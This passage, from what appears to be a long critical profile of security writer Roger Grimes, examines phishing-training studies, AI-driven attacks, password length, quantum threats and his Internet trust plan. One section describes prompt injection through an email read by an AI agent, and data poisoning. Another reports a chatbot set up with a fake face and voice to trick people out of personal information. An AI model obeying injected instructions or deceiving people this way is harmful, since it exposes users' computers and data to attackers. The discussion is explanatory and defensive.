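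Employees also had to take an annual security course with material from KnowBe4. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had completed it and how likely they were to fail a test. Even people who were overdue for the course did about as well as those who had finished it in the past month. The study had no group that never took the course, so it couldn't measure the course's total effect. But earlier research found that what people learn from such training fades within months, so recent trainees should have done better if the course worked.

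More than half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of all sessions. Interactive training had the best result. People who had completed at least one interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than people in the same groups who hadn't.

This might be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues think the training itself probably helped, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who didn't. That is some evidence, but an interactive session required an answer to every question, so finishing one may be a better sign of carefulness than clicking a button at the end of a static page.

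### Grimes's reply

SC Media, a security news site, asked Grimes to respond in August 2025. He wrote in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* that such claims come from "limited, sub-optimal studies" that never run training the way KnowBe4 recommends. He said that customers who follow its advice see click rates fall from more than 30 percent to under 5 percent. He also said that four in ten companies have a data breach each year, but fewer than 3 percent of KnowBe4's customers have ever had one while using its services.

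Grimes acknowledged that he works for a company in this business and "certainly" has a bias, and told readers to ask any company with a training programme whether it was worthwhile. He also described a talk at that month's Black Hat security conference where about 90 percent of the audience raised their hands to say training works. The talk probably presented this trial, since the slides for Dameff and Mirian (2025), *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, include that poll. The show of hands is weak evidence that training works, because the audience were security professionals, many of whom presumably run such programmes.

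His complaint about how studies run training is only partly right about this trial. The trial met his standard of one simulated test a month. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports that the annual course took 35 to 40 minutes, which is within the range he recommends. Two of the groups saw the warning signs in the email they had clicked on, as he also recommends. But employees didn't get the short monthly lessons he calls for. In a typical month only about 10 percent of them clicked, and the rest got no training. Grimes doesn't mention that the annual course was KnowBe4's.

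KnowBe4's advice on frequency also varies. In its January 2025 announcement about breaches, KnowBe4 (2025) defined an effective programme as at least monthly training and tests, while another version on its site recommends at least quarterly. The trial tested people more often than the quarterly standard requires.

Grimes could have defended KnowBe4 better in his reply by pointing out that the control group received the same simulated emails as everyone else. He and Kraemer consider such tests high-quality training in themselves. If people learn just from being tested, all five groups would have improved, and the comparison between them would not have shown it. The trial was a good measure of the effect of adding a training page.

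Ho and colleagues also cite a similar result from outside the hospital system. In a 15-month randomised experiment at another large organisation, employees who got training after clicking failed later tests more often than those who got none. Neither study covers every kind of training, though. Ho and colleagues also didn't look at whether training makes people report phishing faster, which matters because an early report can protect everyone else who received the same email.

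They suggest spending on technical measures instead, particularly hardware MFA and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Grimes objects that successful social engineering has already gotten past every technical defense. This is a good argument against relying on email filters, but hardware MFA and password managers work after someone has clicked. *Fighting Phishing* recommends password managers and phishing-resistant MFA. Neither would stop an employee from paying a fake invoice, so companies still need the policies and some training.

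### What KnowBe4's figures show

The company's latest data, from 42 million simulated tests, show the same pattern as Grimes's reply. According to KnowBe4 (2026), the average failure rate was 33.2 percent before training, 20.1 percent after 90 days and 4.2 percent after a year. The announcement calls this a 79 percent drop, but that is the drop from the 90-day rate. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026), a summary on its blog, correctly gives the drop from the rate before training as 87 percent.

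These are before-and-after figures with no untrained group for comparison. In the 2023 edition, the baseline covered all users, while the later rates covered only those who had received training. Easier emails, or the departure of employees who clicked often, could also lower the rate. Baselines vary widely. KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025) gives a baseline of 53.6 percent for large healthcare and pharmaceutical organisations, but only 9.7 percent of UC San Diego Health's employees failed in the trial's first month. Those employees had already taken annual training, but the choice of emails probably explains much of the gap.

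The white paper by Grimes and Kraemer shows a smaller improvement. Across 32.6 million users, 12.8 percent failed their first test and 8.2 percent failed their latest one. Many of those users may have joined companies that already had a training programme, which would explain the lower starting point. Still, the average failure rate in the company's largest dataset did not fall "from over 30 percent to under 5".

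For users active for at least five years, the paper also breaks down the improvement by how often they got tests and how often they got training:

| Frequency of tests | Improvement with training at least monthly | Improvement with training less than once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly or more | 96% | 89% |
| Every two weeks | 83% | 82% |
| Monthly | 74% | 74% |
| Every two months | 50% | 72% |
| Quarterly | 53% | 53% |
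| Less than quarterly | 35% | 41% |

People who are tested more often improve much more, but more frequent training makes little difference, and in two rows the people with less training did better. Grimes and Kraemer acknowledge that testing has more influence. This fits the trial surprisingly well, since both suggest that training adds little for people who already get regular tests. Practice probably makes people better at passing tests, but KnowBe4's figures can't show how much of that is skill at spotting real phishing and how much is just familiarity with KnowBe4's emails.

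The comparison of breaches is weaker. For *Effective Security Awareness Training Really Does Reduce Breaches*, Grimes and Kraemer looked up KnowBe4's current US customers in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database. KnowBe4 reports that 97.6 percent of them have had no public breach since 2005, so "fewer than 3 percent" counts only breaches that became public. The "four in ten companies" must come from a much broader count, because the whole database had only about 12,000 entries when Grimes used it for his earlier research on root causes.

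KnowBe4 also says that organisations with effective training are 8.3 times less likely to appear on public breach lists in a given year. This comparison at least uses the same measure, public breaches, for both groups. But companies that pay for training may also spend more on other defences, and a count of current customers leaves out any that quit after a breach.

It also reports that 73 percent of current customers' breaches happened before they started the training. The dates make this figure less impressive. For a customer that joined in 2020, three-quarters of the period from 2005 to 2025 came before the training, so if breaches happened at a steady rate and training had no effect, about 75 percent of them would still have happened before it started.

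This evidence doesn't prove that KnowBe4's full programme fails. The company has enough customers to test it by randomly assigning some to get the monthly lessons later than others. Until someone runs such a trial, the randomised evidence supports a small benefit from training pages, and Grimes's claim of a much larger benefit is unproven.

### Which training pages work?

A later study suggests that the content of the page matters. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one test, 20 percent clicked on the next, compared with 9 percent of those who hadn't clicked.

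Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked was sent to a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the click. The university also didn't assign the pages at random.

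The increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or rules of thumb, or explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email made the increase slightly worse. Grimes recommends both marking the signs and encouraging reports, but this study supports only encouraging reports.

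## What does he expect from AI and quantum computers, and how would he secure the Internet?

For more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Grimes ended his talks on AI by reassuring audiences that, although AI attacks were coming, the attacks likely to hit them would still use the old methods. In March 2024, he wrote in *How Much Will AI Help Cybercriminals?* (Grimes, 2024) that "no one knows" how much worse AI would make cybercrime, and that anyone who gave an answer was guessing or making it up.

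He dropped the reassurance in 2025 and later dated the change to developments between March and July. In March he still wrote, in *Autonomous Agentic AI-Enabled Deepfake Social Engineering Malware is Coming Your Way!* (Grimes, 2025), that malware worked much as it had when he took it apart for John McAfee. By July he was predicting, in *AI Attacks Are Coming in a Big Way Now!* (Grimes, 2025), that by 2026 AI would be the main way people were attacked.

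### What changed his mind

Deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that imitate a real person, influenced him most. Grimes (2025) describes how they developed in *The Rapid Advancement of Malicious AI Is Changing Cyberdefense Forevermore*. By early 2024 a criminal could make a video of someone's boss from a photo and a short recording, but had to prepare every clip in advance. In one case, a victim joined a Zoom call where everyone else was fake. When he asked a question they had no clip to answer, the criminals ended the call and blamed the connection, but he still sent them 25 million dollars.

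In early 2025 Grimes and his colleagues saw a Chinese website that let users take on a celebrity's face in real time, and tools that also copied the voice soon followed. His colleague Perry Carpenter then gave a chatbot a fake face and voice and told it to trick people out of personal information, leaving it to choose its own words. Grimes also cites contests between AI and human social engineers, which the humans won in 2023, narrowly won in 2024 and lost in 2025.

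AI was getting better at finding software flaws too. An AI tool called XBOW found more flaws than any human in a contest run by HackerOne, a community of security researchers. Grimes expected criminals to catch up quickly because, in his experience, malicious uses of AI appear in common hacking tools 6 to 12 months after researchers first show them.

### Did AI take over hacking in 2026?

In *New Book! How AI and Quantum Impact Cyber Threats and Defenses*, published in February, Grimes (2026) predicted that most malicious hacking would move "from human hands to AI bots" that year. The year is nearly over, but the forecast is hard to judge because he has worded it in different ways. In November 2025 he wrote both that AI would drive most attacks and that most hacking would be "AI-enabled". An attack is AI-enabled if a criminal asks a chatbot to polish a phishing email, even though a person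 is still doing the hacking.

In a webinar posted in April, *AI and Quantum Computing Impacts on Cybersecurity* (Grimes, 2026), he made the stronger claim that automated AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction, would do most hacking by the end of 2026. His May slides, *How AI Impacts Patch Management* (Grimes, 2026), give a much looser timeframe, listing "fully autonomous hackbots" under predictions for "At Least to Mid-Term Years". He had acknowledged in November that his timing might be slightly off.

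The weaker claim is plausible. In July 2025 Grimes reported that 82.6 percent of phishing emails were written with AI tools, though this figure comes from Egress, a part of KnowBe4, and it is hard to tell from an email whether AI wrote it. He told theCUBE (2026), a technology interview channel, that Chainalysis had found AI-enabled scams to be worth 4.5 times as much as other scams. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, is a more independent source. But its figure measures the value of scams, not how many use AI, and the best-organised gangs may have adopted AI first.

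Grimes has much less evidence for the stronger claim. In November 2025 he gave two early examples of criminals using AI agents. One was a program the security company ESET had announced in August, which he called the first ransomware attack using AI. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, and nobody had used it in an attack. The other was a real crime spree against 17 organisations. Anthropic reported that a hacker had used its AI to automate most of it, but the hacker was still running the operation.

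The annual reports from Verizon and Mandiant can't settle the question, because their main categories cover how attackers got in, not whether a person or an AI carried out the attack. Mandiant's latest report also covers 2025.

The evidence of what AI can do is better. The May slides cite Anthropic's Mythos as an AI that finds many flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Grimes also describes Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017 and let any ordinary user take full control of a machine. A researcher using AI found it in about an hour.

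He expects more than 100,000 published vulnerabilities in 2026, up from about 48,000 in 2025, with half found by AI and half in code that AI writes. He expects the number to fall after this spike, perhaps significantly, but the time to patch to stay short. His slides give the average time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack as 1.6 days, then as 10 hours only a few weeks later. Such a fast change may be due as much to how the average is calculated as to what attackers are doing, but companies would be unwise to wait a month to patch either way.

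AI probably helped with a large share of attacks in 2026. That autonomous agents carried out most of them remains unproven.

### AI systems as targets

AI systems are also a new target for attackers. In *So Many AI Attacks, It Made Quantum Seem Easy* (Grimes, 2026), he lists more than 20 kinds of attack on them, so many that his 2026 book covers them in a separate chapter from attacks that use AI. Writing a month after he predicted that AI would take over hacking, he also notes that most news of new AI attacks is about attacks on AI, not by it.

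His main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI will read. For example, an attacker could email instructions to an employee whose AI agent summarises her messages. If the agent obeyed them, the attacker could gain control of her computer without her clicking on anything. Another attack, data poisoning, corrupts the data an AI learns from. Attackers also target the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that connects AI to other programs and data.

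Grimes wants companies to protect both their employees and the AI agents those employees use. He recommends working out how an attacker could abuse each agent, keeping a human involved in critical decisions, and not trusting agents too much too early. He considers deepfake detection software unreliable, so he applies his usual rule for phishing and advises checking any unexpected message that asks for something new. He also says companies will need AI to patch their systems fast enough.

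This is reasonable advice, but it also fits what his employer sells. KnowBe4 offers AI agents that run its training, as well as security for customers' own agents. Grimes told theCUBE that letting the AI run the training programme lowered risk about three times as much as leaving it to a human administrator. He also said that employees fail more of the AI's tests, which he considers good because they then get more training. Yet KnowBe4 presents falling failure rates as proof that its training works. Harder tests could explain the difference, but a company that counts both more and fewer failures as success needs another measure, such as real break-ins, and he didn't give one.

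He has said less about AI's wider effects. In February 2026 he wrote of "serious concerns" about the jobs AI was taking and threats to "our way of life". A month later, in *[Arms Race] Hackers Use AI. Here’s Why Defenders Must Too* (Grimes, 2026), he called himself an "AI realist" and said he didn't think AI would kill everyone or replace all jobs. He expects people who run security training to spend less time on repetitive work and more on strategy. He is hopeful about security for the first time in his career, because defenders invented AI and spend more on it than criminals do.

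### Why 25-character passwords?

Grimes used to recommend at least 12 characters for a truly random password and 20 for one that a person made up. In *Your Password Needs To Be 25 Characters or Longer* (Grimes, 2026), he raises both to about 25. He still prefers phishing-resistant MFA, then a password manager. He notes that length helps only when an attacker guesses at a login page or tries to crack a stolen password hash, not when a user gives the password away or an attacker steals it.

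Grimes wants made-up passwords to be longer because AI is good at finding patterns in how people choose them. In a 2017 test, an AI tool called PassGAN helped crack 51 to 73 percent more passwords than a standard program alone. In a 2025 study of another tool, the gains ranged from a few percent to a third. Grimes estimates that AI has the same effect as shortening a password by two to five characters, so he adds five. He admits that he isn't an expert on this and that the data are poor.

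AI can't find patterns in a truly random password, but a quantum computer could find the password faster than an ordinary computer. A 12-character password drawn from the 95 characters on a keyboard has about 5 × 10²³ possibilities. At 100 trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 170 years. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would need roughly the square root of that number of steps, about 7 × 10¹¹. An ordinary computer would need about as many guesses for a six-character password, so doubling a password's length restores its protection. In the webinar Grimes said that Grover's algorithm makes guessing "twice as fast", which is wrong. One extra character would far more than offset a doubling of speed.

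StaySafeOnline's *My Password Needs to Be How Long?* (2025) recommends only 16 random characters. That is enough for now, and Grimes himself says a random password needs no more than 12 until a capable quantum computer exists. Many sites also reject 25-character passwords.

### When is Q-Day?

Quantum computers threaten public-key encryption far more than passwords. RSA, a common form of this encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. In 1994 Peter Shor devised an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do this quickly. Q-Day is the day a quantum computer can first break the public-key encryption in common use, which protects bank connections, software updates and much else. Grimes wrote *Cryptography Apocalypse* (2019) about preparing for it. In February 2026 he said he did not "see any way" that it wouldn't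 come before 2030.

He puts the requirement at about 8,193 "stable entangled qubits". A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, and can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures it. Known designs for Shor's algorithm need about 2n qubits to break an n-bit RSA key, so his figure fits a 4,096-bit key (2 × 4,096 + 1 = 8,193). Breaking the more common 2,048-bit key would take about 4,097. Grimes also applies the number to elliptic-curve encryption, which uses much shorter keys and a different calculation.

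Physical qubits, the ones in actual machines, make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them, often hundreds or more, into one error-corrected or "logical" qubit. The 8,193 stable qubits must be logical ones. Grimes wrote that dozens of companies already had hundreds of stable qubits, but machines of that size had hundreds of physical qubits, so he made the gap look much smaller than it was.

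Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer with fewer than a million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in under a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated that it would take 20 million. This drop in the estimate is a better argument for urgency than the manufacturers' promises Grimes uses. He cites IonQ's plan for 8,000 stable qubits by 2029 and 800,000 by 2030, a hundredfold increase in a year.

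According to Grimes, the US government wants organisations to start phasing out the vulnerable encryption by 2030 and stop using it by 2035. He expected the government to bring those dates forward. They are deadlines for replacing encryption, not forecasts of Q-Day. *Rethinking Cyber Risks in the Age of AI and Quantum Technology* (2025) predicts that standard encryption will weaken "over the next decade", which is vaguer but easier to defend. Q-Day could come before 2030, but Grimes is too certain that it will.

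His practical advice applies whenever Q-Day comes, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it afterward, and most companies need years to replace their encryption. He tells them to list their important data and what protects it, isolate the most sensitive data, and move to the new algorithms that the US standards agency NIST has approved.

Ben Rothke, who had earlier praised *A Data-Driven Computer Defense*, reviewed the 2026 book for RSA Conference's website and wrote that Grimes "wisely avoids sensationalism" about quantum computing. He was praising the book for treating the move to new encryption as a long job that needs careful planning. That praise is fair, but it doesn't fit the forecasts Grimes used to announce the book. Rothke notes that he has known Grimes for many years.

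### The plan to fix the Internet

Grimes has spent even longer on a plan to make the whole Internet safer. He traces it to a June 2006 InfoWorld column, "Hackers keep hacking because they can", in which he argued that criminals attack computers because they rarely get caught. In June 2007 he proposed a solution in two columns called "The security solution revolution". He returned to the subject so often that his editor asked him to stop writing about it. He then developed the plan in white papers and, most fully, in *Taming the Hacking Storm* (2025).

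Grimes thinks the underlying problem is that the Internet makes people anonymous by default. In the 2011 white paper, he wrote that if people could confirm who an email came from, "we would end all spam and phishing". He would let each side of a connection check how far it can trust the other.

Suppose an employee wants to see her pay records on a payroll company's website. Under the plan, the connection would work like this:

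1. **Identity.** A provider checks who she is and gives her a login with a published level of assurance. In the 2011 version, levels run from 0 for an unknown connection to 65,000 for someone verified in person with biometrics and a background check. The payroll company might let anyone read its public documents, but require a medium level for pay records and a high one for withdrawing money.
2. **Device.** Her computer proves which machine it is and that nobody has tampered with the software that starts it.
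3. **Software.** The operating system and applications must also be trustworthy. Grimes thinks this part is already fairly close.
4. **Network.** Her data travels over a trusted path. In 2011 he proposed gateways that would label traffic with a trust rating, so that the receiving network could inspect well-rated traffic less and deliver it faster.
5. **Lookup service.** The payroll company's computer asks a global service whether anyone has reported her machine or network as compromised. Grimes compares it to DNS, the system that finds the numerical address for a website's name.

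The lookup service could also spread warnings. For a worm as fast as SQL Slammer, Grimes wants firewalls to receive the warning and block the attack automatically.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most common objection. Grimes replies that nobody has to give up anonymity, because people could choose how much to reveal to each site. They could also use a pseudonym, which would hide their identity from the site but not from the provider. But each site could turn anonymous visitors away, and if the plan succeeded and most useful sites did so, people would have little real choice about staying anonymous. Grimes concedes that people would lose some privacy, and that the plan might discriminate against those who can't afford newer equipment.

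Pseudonyms also leave the provider with a record that a government could demand. In the white paper, Grimes says he would "strongly fight" any law that made him show the government his information for basic services without a court order. This expresses his values, but it doesn't stop a government that controls the provider.

Contributors to the *Boston Review* forum had already disagreed about this. In *Protecting the Internet Without Wrecking It*, Jonathan Zittrain favoured help from the Internet's own community. The summary above Grimes's response reads, "Fixing web insecurity requires more than a caring community." Another respondent warned that the usual security proposals would produce "a safe and authoritarian network".

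A trusted machine can also be hijacked. Grimes accepts this and relies on the lookup service to flag it, but someone has to notice the break-in first. The AI threats he warns about make that harder, because an employee's agent taken over by prompt injection may still have her verified identity, her trusted device and approved software. When asked in 2011 how he would stop people from maliciously lowering someone else's rating, he said he wasn't sure exactly how it would work.

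Grimes's plan would also need worldwide agreement. Route Fifty's *Like it or not, we're stuck with an insecure information infrastructure* (2009) says people are about as likely to replace the Internet's basic protocols as to re-engineer human DNA. His plan is less drastic because it builds on existing open standards, makes participation voluntary, and would let older equipment pass on the trust labels without reading them. But a voluntary system needs many members before it is worth joining, and in 2011 he admitted that his plan had no advantage big enough to force companies to adopt it.

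### Could it be done in a year?

In the 2025 book Grimes claims that the world could achieve "near-perfect Internet security" in less than a year, with little change or expense. This contradicts his 2011 schedule, which allowed two to three months to organise the experts, then four six-month stages for discussion, public review, decisions and documentation. That adds up to more than two years before companies would begin to build anything.

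"Near-perfect" is also too strong. He writes that software flaws are involved in about a third of breaches, and the book covers secure coding and patching in separate chapters because the main plan doesn't directly solve every problem. Verified identities would make many scams riskier for criminals, which could be a large benefit, but they wouldn't fix software flaws.

Grimes has promoted the plan for about twenty years without getting it adopted. He mostly blames politics and self-interest, since companies would have to put a common goal ahead of their own revenue and governments would have to agree. He thinks adoption will probably require a disaster, such as an attack that shuts down banking or the stock market, much as airport security changed only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He may be right that agreement is harder than engineering, but nobody has tested the complete system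 at scale, so its failure to spread doesn't show that the technology is ready. When critics object, he asks what they would do instead and says he always hears "crickets", but even if they have no better idea, his plan might not work.
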